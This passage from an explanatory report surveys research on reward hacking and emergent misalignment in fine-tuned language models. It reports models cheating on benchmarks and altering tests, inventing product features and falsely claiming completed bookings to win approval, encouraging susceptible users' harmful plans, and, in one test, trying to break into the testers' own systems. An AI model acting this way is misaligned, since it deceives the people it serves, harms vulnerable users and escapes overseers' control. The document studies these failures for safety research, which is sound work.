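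Rates are much higher on CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its tasks fall into ten categories, including mathematics, programming and office work, and each task contains a planted shortcut to a finished answer, which the instructions don't expressly forbid. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the rates ranged from 48.2 per cent for Astra to 81.5 per cent for Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that by October a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, had the lowest rate, at 11 per cent. The next lowest was 39 per cent.

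Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder reports the results in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

| Test | Models | Share of cases with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 | 0–13.9% |
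| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 5 | 7.8–14.1% |
| CheatBench, September 2026 | Range across all tested | 48.2–81.5% |
| CheatBench, October 2026 | Range across all tested | 11–78% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | The 5 lowest only | 0.7–9.5% |

The rate of cheating depends on the test. Astra cheated in nearly half the cases on CheatBench and in fewer than a tenth on Gray Swan's test. A planted answer that the rules don't forbid is easier to use, and easier to excuse, than an attack on the scoring program. Rates also vary by task within a single test. Infobae reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 5 per cent of certain game tasks and in every case of knowledge work, such as writing reports. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular job.

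If the customer's reward had a similar loophole, even Gray Swan's lowest rate would mean three or four cheating answers in a training step of 500. Most customers can train only older or open-weight models, not the five best. DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, was at 75 per cent on CheatBench in October.

Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a test in which the rate of cheating was 80 per cent with the original prompt and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Asking models about their cheating afterwards is also unreliable. In the British tests, they called it wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

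In the most serious incident in those tests, the testers had mistakenly made a task impossible, and a model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. An impossible row in a customer's training file, such as a question with a wrong reference answer, creates the same situation. No honest answer to that row can score, so training can reinforce only responses that score by cheating.

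Cheating can also make a software-scored result impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered neither estimate reliable.

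## Experiments with sales, votes and user approval as the reward

A model that cheats on a software test leaves the customer with software that doesn't work, so the customer has a strong reason to find the flaw in the reward. A company that rewards its model for sales may have no such reason. If the model invents a feature in a sales pitch and a shopper orders the product, the company gets a real sale, which the reward counts correctly, while the buyer gets a product without the promised feature.

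Whether this is reward misspecification depends on the intended goal. If a company wants honest advertising as well as sales, its reward omits honesty, and it faces the losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe for omitted qualities. If it wants only sales, the reward matches the goal, and inventing a product feature isn't reward hacking as defined here. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), however, calls such behaviour reward hacking. It attributes the behaviour to an objective that rewards a change of belief without specifying how the model should achieve it. This explanation treats fair persuasion as part of the goal.

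The usual checks for a faulty measurement compare the reward with what the customer wants, so they can't detect harm to anyone else. A company that checked its trained model against real orders would see an improvement. Someone would have to measure the effect on buyers separately, and the company has little incentive to pay for that. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, note that deceptive marketing typically harms the public rather than the company, unless a court holds the company liable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices.

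Companies already train models on rewards of this kind. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text on Facebook. Meta collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which would get more clicks per view. AdLlama's reward was this model's score, minus a KL penalty and a length penalty. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click rate to roughly 3.3 per cent, from roughly 3.1 per cent with a model trained to imitate selected ads.

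The trial's main outcomes were clicks, views and the number of ads and variations created, none of which shows whether the ads were true. Advertisers chose which texts to run, though, so they could reject false ones. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses the click rate as its objective, with no term for accuracy.

### Competing for a simulated audience

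El and Zou measured both success and honesty. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. The instructions asked for persuasive or popular text that stayed faithful to the source. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 shoppers, voters or readers who each picked one. Each persona was a short biography of a film character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

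One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Text feedback produced slightly larger gains on average. The table gives the text feedback results on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per market. GPT-4o checked the texts for problems.

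| Market | Model | Wins against starting model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
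| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation, but the check only looks for numbers in a text that are missing from its source. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose by two to three percentage points. The check for populist language looks for phrases such as "take back", which aren't necessarily false.

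The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports relative increases, which make small numbers look large. Its 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Its 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 pitches to 27, and is much less certain because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those checks flagged the same share before and after training. The abstract also pairs the marketing figure with a 6.3 per cent sales gain that came from the other training method.

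The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home instead of a biography. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased. But unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly. The kind of fabrication a model learns seems to depend on its audience's preferences.

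False claims explain only a minority of the gains in the sales and social media tasks. The checks flagged 4.8 per cent of the trained Qwen model's posts. If those posts had won all their comparisons instead of half, they would have added 2.4 points to a win rate that rose by 7.5. The same calculation gives 1.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Unless the checks missed many falsehoods, most of the improvement came from something else, such as a livelier style, and a company could give up the false claims and keep most of its gain.

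Both training methods differ from the policy update that a reinforcement fine-tuning service uses. The models learned from one batch of winning texts written by the starting model, and nothing directly made the losing texts less likely. A service scores fresh answers from the updated model at every step, so a rewarded habit can grow over many rounds. The service would also make any claim that the audience disliked less likely. The experiment therefore can't show whether a service would produce more false claims or fewer, and El and Zou leave the group-relative update to later work.

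They did try OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs.

### Users who approve of bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already trained models over many rounds with user approval as the reward. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. The trained model then held the next round of conversations. This repeated training is closer to a reinforcement fine-tuning job than El and Zou's single pass is, although it updates the model differently from such a job.

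Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved acceptably in nearly all conversations before training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one task, the ticket-booking software always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim it had booked the tickets. In another task, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted approval for drinking, gambling or theft. In one conversation, a pharmacist asked about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

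Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging harmful plans, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mix of users. A susceptible minority rewarded such encouragement, and the rest gave higher ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising the others properly.

The model identified susceptible users from notes on each user's character, which described them as gullible or dependent. In follow-up tests, where half the users were susceptible, it also learned to use other cues. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. When there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, it could rely only on how the conversation developed, and it gave harmful answers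 in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

A small minority of susceptible users can be enough because each user rates only their own conversation, so the other 98 per cent don't affect that rating. In a reinforcement fine-tuning job with the group-relative update, answers would be compared only with other answers to the same user. Good behaviour learned from the majority could still carry over to susceptible users, but less so if the prompt contained a cue that separated the two groups. A company that adds customer profiles to its prompts may supply such a cue unintentionally.

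Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. They first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. The model remained almost as harmful in the therapy task, although it scored better on public tests for flattery and toxicity. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, even a model trained without the safety examples scored no differently from the starting model on those public tests.

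The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. It reduced harm in several tasks, but none of the four versions was best in every task. In the therapy task, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from borderline cases. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming false bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors.

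Later results are mixed. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. In tests with real users, a weight of 0.1 produced 9.7 per cent more hearts than a weight of zero, and 0.3 produced 28 per cent more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

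The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and too much training on users' heart reactions led it to end replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart when they closed a conversation, which may be why it learned to say goodbye. Both this behaviour and the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 show that training on real users' approval can reward empty behaviour. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

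*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used the group-relative update that El and Zou had left for future work. Its agents showed no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps. Fifty steps is short for research, and none of the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in a judge took hold that early. But many customer jobs run for 50 steps or fewer, so the result may be a fair guide to them.

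### Whether real people reward falsehoods

The main objection to these experiments is that simulated audiences may be easier to deceive than people. A model playing a shopper can judge only from the two pitches, while a real shopper may know the product, read reviews or return it. El and Zou accept that real users could penalise invented facts, and add that a simulated audience may simply prefer text in its own style.

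El and Zou tested part of this with 38 people, who chose between pitches that Llama had written before and after training. The trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent with simulated shoppers. They treated the choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. The test supports the claim that the sales gain carries over to people. It doesn't show that people reward lies, because it used only 49 products and, at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 per cent, about one of the trained model's pitches would have been misleading.

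Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a few people to reward bad answers. Their claim is plausible for the booking task, since no user can penalise an error that the software hides. The claim is harder to judge for the therapy task, where real users might be less consistent or give fewer cues. Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment with real users, which they say would have been costly and ethically difficult.

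A much larger experiment with people suggests that false claims can increase even when they don't persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models. In some conversations, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's opinion most. With two Llama models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

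The selected replies also contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. To test whether the falsehoods helped, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. That model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, they found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people better than accurate ones. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims.

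This partly supports the objection, because these people didn't favour lies as such, but rewarding persuasion still led to more lies. The reward model only selected replies and did not change the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect of training would be. In commerce, the difference between simulated and real buyers may also shrink, because, as El and Zou note, a language model will be the real audience if people let AI assistants shop for them.

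### Adding a penalty for false claims

A company that wants honest sales can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a checker finds a false claim:

reward = share of shoppers who choose the pitch − λ × (1 if the checker finds a false claim, otherwise 0)

λ (lambda) is the penalty subtracted from a pitch's score for a false claim. Suppose an honest pitch wins 50 per cent of shoppers and a false one 56 per cent (invented values), and the checker never errs. In a group with two of each, the group-relative update gives the false pitches a weight of +1 and the honest ones −1. With λ = 0.05, a false pitch scores 0.51 and an honest one 0.50, but the weights stay the same because the update rescales the scores. With λ = 0.07, the false pitch scores 0.49 and the weights reverse. Real scores vary more, so the change would be less abrupt, but a penalty that is slightly too small could still have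 almost no effect.

Missed false claims cause a different problem. If the checker misses one of the two false pitches at λ = 0.07, the scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.56. The missed pitch gets a weight of +1.71, and both honest pitches get −0.45. If the checker misses half of all false claims at random, any λ above 0.12 makes false pitches score lower than honest ones on average. If it always misses one kind of false claim, no λ can penalise that kind, and training favours it. The filter in the booking task failed in a similar way.

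A very high penalty can make pitches uninformative. Suppose the penalty λ is 1 and the checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of pitches that state a true, specific detail. Including the detail then lowers the reward by 0.05 on average. If the detail wins only 2 per cent more shoppers, the model gets a higher reward by leaving it out, and buyers learn less about the product.

The company must also decide what counts as deception, because a pitch can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures of deception, including a count of falsehoods and one called belief misalignment, with human ratings. It also uses reinforcement learning to reduce deceptive behaviour. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* also considers coercive persuasion, which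 a penalty on false statements would not address.

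## Experiments on behaviour outside the rewarded task

Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every answer, so a reward on one task can also change replies that the reward function never scores. For example, a company that trains a model to sell watches can check the model's sales pitches, but it will probably never ask it about medicine or politics, although a shopper might.

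In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an extreme case of this in supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security hole. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment. But the model had thousands of bad answers to imitate, whereas a customer's reward function supplies only scores.

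### A judge that rewards wrong answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training on scores alone can change a model's behaviour outside the rewarded task. The researchers, at OpenAI, used an internal version of the company's reinforcement fine-tuning service. The tasks were writing code and giving advice on health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 synthetic requests for training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 judged the responses, with instructions to give higher scores to more vulnerable code and more inaccurate advice. In control runs, the instructions rewarded secure code and accurate advice instead.

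Researchers trained two versions of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. One had the usual safety training. The other, called helpful-only, had gone through a similar process without the safety data, though it still refused some requests.

To look for changes outside the rewarded task, Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 of Betley's questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. GPT-4o rated each reply for malice from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. To count, a reply had to show an intent to harm or control people, or encourage something illegal or clearly destructive. Odd or rambling replies didn't count. Before training, both versions of o3-mini had a misalignment rate of 0 per cent.

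The test partly overlaps with the training tasks. Ten of the 44 questions concern health and six concern dangerous activities, so some of the test would resemble the tasks on which a model had learned to give bad health advice. Answers to the questions about power, money and human nature are better evidence of a broad change.

As training on the bad rewards continued, the models became more misaligned and less coherent. Wang and colleagues therefore reported results from the last checkpoint at which at most 5 per cent of replies were off-topic or garbled, and at most 15 per cent were off-topic, garbled, satirical or refusals. The reported misalignment is near the worst that a coherent model reached, so a customer who stopped training earlier would probably see less.

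Misalignment appeared in many of the domains, and the helpful-only models showed substantially more of it than the safety-trained ones. The exception was the safety-trained model rewarded for wrong health advice, which gave no misaligned answers at any point. Its training collapsed, and it never earned a high reward. Wang and colleagues do not explain the collapse. The model may have given dangerous health advice too rarely for training to reinforce it, but a technical fault in the run could have produced the same result.

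The control models quickly reached the maximum reward and never became misaligned. They had the same judge and training service as the misaligned models, so the misalignment came from the kind of answer that earned the reward, not from reinforcement fine-tuning itself.

Safety training had made no such difference when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. This is consistent with the group-relative calculation, which can strengthen an answer only after the model has produced it. In the training curves they compared, misalignment also took many more steps to appear in reinforcement learning than in supervised training.

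### How a score could change a whole character

The bad answers used in supervised training usually come from a model instructed to be wrong, and the trained model might pick up its tone and attitude as well as its mistakes. Reinforcement fine-tuning provides a score instead, which contains no text to copy. A judge that uses five levels conveys at most 2.3 bits of information about an answer, while a few sentences of text contain hundreds. Wang and colleagues argue that so little information couldn't describe a malicious character in detail. They conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

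The argument makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Together, the scores for thousands of answers carry much more than 2.3 bits of information. But all of those scores were for the rewarded task, and none rewarded the model for recommending crime to a person short of money, so whatever linked car advice to crime must have come from the model.

Wang and colleagues looked for the link inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active each became on the 44 questions after training on bad answers, and kept the top 1,000. They then amplified these one at a time in the original model to see which made its replies malicious, and suppressed the most effective ones in the misaligned models to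 see whether their replies stopped being malicious.

Ten features stood out. In ordinary text, the strongest is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. They could distinguish every misaligned model in that comparison from every aligned one by the increase in this feature's activity. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

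Their explanation is that the model learned to write in the voices of many characters during its original training on large amounts of text. A malicious or sarcastic character often gives bad advice, so strengthening that character is a quick way to produce more of it. Doing so also brings out the character's opinions on theft and power. In one check, they amplified the toxic persona in the original GPT-4o without further training. The model became better at predicting every set of obviously or subtly wrong advice they tried, and worse at predicting nearly all the sets of correct advice.

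These measurements come from GPT-4o after supervised training, while the evidence for the reinforcement-trained models is their written reasoning. Models rewarded for wrong advice referred to a persona other than ChatGPT on many more questions than the original or control models did. In another case, the original helpful-only model was asked about men and women and planned a diplomatic reply as ChatGPT, but after being rewarded for insecure code, it planned to answer as a "bad boy". This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the same feature was responsible.

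Other researchers are less convinced by the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes Betley's original reference to a malicious persona as vague. It instead examines whether the starting model already represents the narrow task and the broader behaviour as similar, which would make the spread less surprising. It also cites Soligo and colleagues' argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task, which supports Wang's point about a thin signal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment and reports that small changes to the training data greatly altered the behaviour.

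### Cheating on software tests

Customers are probably more likely to leave a loophole in a software test than to ask for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also studied this case, using a model from the o3-mini family trained on real programming tasks. Its reward function didn't detect when the model altered the tests, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80 per cent of the time. A second copy, trained on the same tasks with a stricter reward function, almost never cheated.

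Both copies scored 0 per cent on the 44 questions. On other tests, the copy that cheated was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Some of the deception would matter to an ordinary customer. For instance, that copy was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it couldn't use.

A model can score zero on the 44 questions and still have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard test's rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned, and that the test can count a loss of ability as malice. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed widely in what they did wrong.

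Taylor and colleagues studied milder cheating in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). *RH-Detect* (2026) describes their data as short language and coding tasks whose prompts state a flawed scoring method. Each task comes with one answer that exploits the flaw and one honest attempt. To give an invented example, if the prompt said that a summary would be scored by how many key terms it contained, the exploiting answer could be a bare list of terms.

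Taylor and colleagues trained models on answers that exploited the reward. The models then cheated on tasks outside their training, and some also became misaligned in unrelated ways. The training was supervised, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement training on a customer's reward function would produce the same behaviour.

Supervised training can also make a model more likely to cheat during later reinforcement learning. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built number puzzles in which a program can check both whether an answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct. When 1 per cent of the supervised examples contained cheating, open-weight models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning then made them cheat more and in other domains. Some companies train a small model on a larger one's answers before applying a reward, so a few undetected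 cheats in those answers could have a disproportionate effect.

### A replication in an open model

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to repeat Anthropic's experiment on cheating in programming tasks. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the available tricks. Training used the group-relative update and ran for 24 steps, about as long as the job in OpenAI's published log.

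Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by having a second model engage the trained model in 101 kinds of scenario designed to bring out bad behaviour. Two further scenarios gave the trained model a motive and an opportunity to harm a colleague. They combined the results into one score. They also ran each set-up several times, because runs of this kind vary.

Runs that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem by the end, and their misalignment rose as the cheating spread. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. This comparison alone could mislead, since chance decided which runs cheated and the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, a third group trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed didn't become more misaligned either. Together, these results are good evidence that learning to cheat, rather than training on code, caused the rise in misalignment.

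How a model understands cheating also seems to affect its behaviour outside the task. When the training prompt called cheating acceptable, models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same attitude before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model came to speak well of cheating, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents.

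When documents tied cheating to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat then expressed those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association but are less effective at replacing an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This fits the persona account well. If the link comes from the text a model first learned from, models with different early training could respond differently to the same reward.

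Results with other open-weight models are mixed. Some have learned to cheat reliably on coding tasks while their behaviour elsewhere changed weakly, irregularly or hardly at all, and nobody has established why. In their runs, Jose and Stastny told the model in its prompt which tricks existed, which a customer would not do. This could affect how the model interprets cheating as well as how soon it starts.

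### Rewards for correct answers

Most customers reward something they want. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), from Duke University and Amazon, found that such rewards did little damage to safety on average. They tested six Qwen2.5 models before and after training with rewards for correct mathematics or working code. They sent each model 1,418 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether it had complied.

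Across all six, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points. It rose by about 25 points in two models trained on mathematics with supervised learning. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and three models trained from it on mathematics. This is the fairest comparison because the trained models share a starting point and a subject.

| Requests | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Supervised, OpenThinker | Supervised, s1.1 |
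|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed harmful requests (1,000) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Physical safety (100) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement training harmed the model much less than supervised training harmed either of the supervised models. The model still gave 58 more harmful answers to the 1,000 mixed requests than before, too many to attribute to chance. On that set, four of the six reinforcement-trained models got worse, by between 0.6 and 5.8 percentage points. The average improved because the other two were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had complied with 62.6 per cent of the requests before training and so had more room to improve. A customer who starts with a well-behaved model should expect little change, but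 may see a small increase in harmful answers.

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why safety might survive. It starts from the KL formula, with w = exp(success rate / β) as the multiplier for each way of answering. From this it follows that

change in the safe share = covariance of safety and w ÷ mean of w

If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and the safe share stays the same. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of answers are unsafe, and that unsafe answers succeed 70 per cent of the time and safe ones 50 per cent. At β = 0.2, the unsafe share then rises to 23 per cent. A reward for correct arithmetic probably meets the independence condition. A reward for sales may not, and Wang's rewards for bad advice clearly violate it.

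However, the formula treats each question separately. The reward is constant for a question outside the rewarded task, so the ideal trained model would answer it exactly as before. A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one task can change its answers to others. The formula leaves out this kind of effect, which includes emergent misalignment. The experiments therefore support the safety of ordinary rewards better than the theorem does.

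Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, whereas the questions in Wang's test are mostly innocent, so any malice has to come from the model. The nearest evidence from Wang's test is the control runs, in which rewarding accurate advice and secure code caused no misalignment.

### Reversing the change

Emergent misalignment may be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and continued its supervised training on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one ambiguous answer was still classed as misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues say in their summary that 200 examples are enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

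The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A customer who fixed the general behaviour with unrelated good examples could therefore still have a model that keeps the original fault in the task it was fine-tuned for. Removing that fault would take good examples from that task.

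*An Emergent Mirage* also found almost immediate recovery at first, but this depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This weakens the claim that a handful of good examples is always enough for recovery, though it doesn't show that Wang's result had the same cause.

Once suppressed, the behaviour may not return during further training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), models repaired by five methods were trained further on unrelated tasks, and in every case fewer than 1 per cent of their answers were misaligned afterwards. The methods differed clearly on a harder test, which was retraining on the bad behaviour itself.

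Stopping early could avoid much of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping before then eliminated the misalignment and kept 93 per cent of task performance on average. Misalignment was harder to separate from task learning with medical data, where early stopping prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in only 67 per cent of cases. The evidence for early stopping and the other repairs comes mainly from supervised training. Wang and colleagues tested their reversal on GPT-4o, not on the o3-mini models trained with rewards.

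### How closely an honest mistake resembles these rewards

The judge in Wang's main experiment gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones on every question. A customer could create the same reward by accident, for instance by writing a rubric in which 1 is the best mark and 5 the worst for a platform that always maximises the score. The fault would be serious but easy to spot, because anyone who read a few of the trained model's answers would see that they were wrong.

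Most mistakes in a reward function leave good answers with high scores but let some bad ones score as well or better. Only supervised training experiments have shown how many bad answers it takes to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples in total and found mild misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. At 5 per cent, the misalignment score was zero, although the toxic persona feature was already more active.

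An answer key with one wrong entry in 20 is probably less risky than those mixtures, because a wrong entry has an effect only if the model happens to give the matching answer. A supervised example pushes the model towards the wrong answer even if the model would not have written it.

The source of the errors may matter as much as their number. The bad advice in those mixtures came from a model instructed to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed human material, including low-quality answers to mathematics questions and vulnerable code from public projects, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned among models that remained coherent. A customer's faulty reference answers are more like careless human errors than deliberate bad advice. The result is therefore some of the best available evidence that an ordinary mistake won't produce a malicious model, although it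 too comes from supervised training.

That reassurance depends on a sound starting model. Before fine-tuning, a helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 7 per cent of the questions, in a few narrow areas. After training on harmless human data, the rate rose to as much as three times that, mostly in the same areas. A customer who starts with an open-weight model stripped of its safety training could face this problem even with a perfect reward.

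Rewards for sales or approval fall between a careless error and a request for bad advice. A model that tells a gambler to go ahead, or invents a product feature, behaves more like a dishonest character than one that pads an explanation with true sentences. If the persona account is right, the first two behaviours should spread to other tasks more than the padding does. The little evidence available doesn't show this. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with a small minority of susceptible users did no worse on public tests than its starting model, though they didn't test it on Betley's questions.

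The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that harmless-looking shortcuts can develop into deception and gaming of oversight. The experiments with o3-mini and Llama support this for loopholes in software tests, which are easy to leave by mistake. No experiment described here has found that a rubric that omits brevity, or a text match that rejects "Yes" because of its capital letter, affects a model's answers to unrelated questions.

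## Observations of reward writers and of systems in use

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the flaw in the reward or knew where to look for it, so the results can't show how often people make these mistakes when trying to write a good reward. Some researchers have watched people write rewards, and a few companies have described what went wrong when they trained models for real use.

### Thirty experts and a simple task

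In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train a simulated agent. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. It counts as fed only if it ate in the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

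Participants could have quickly written a perfect reward by giving 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Yet 29 of the 30 used reward shaping, meaning they also rewarded steps towards the goal, such as not being thirsty.

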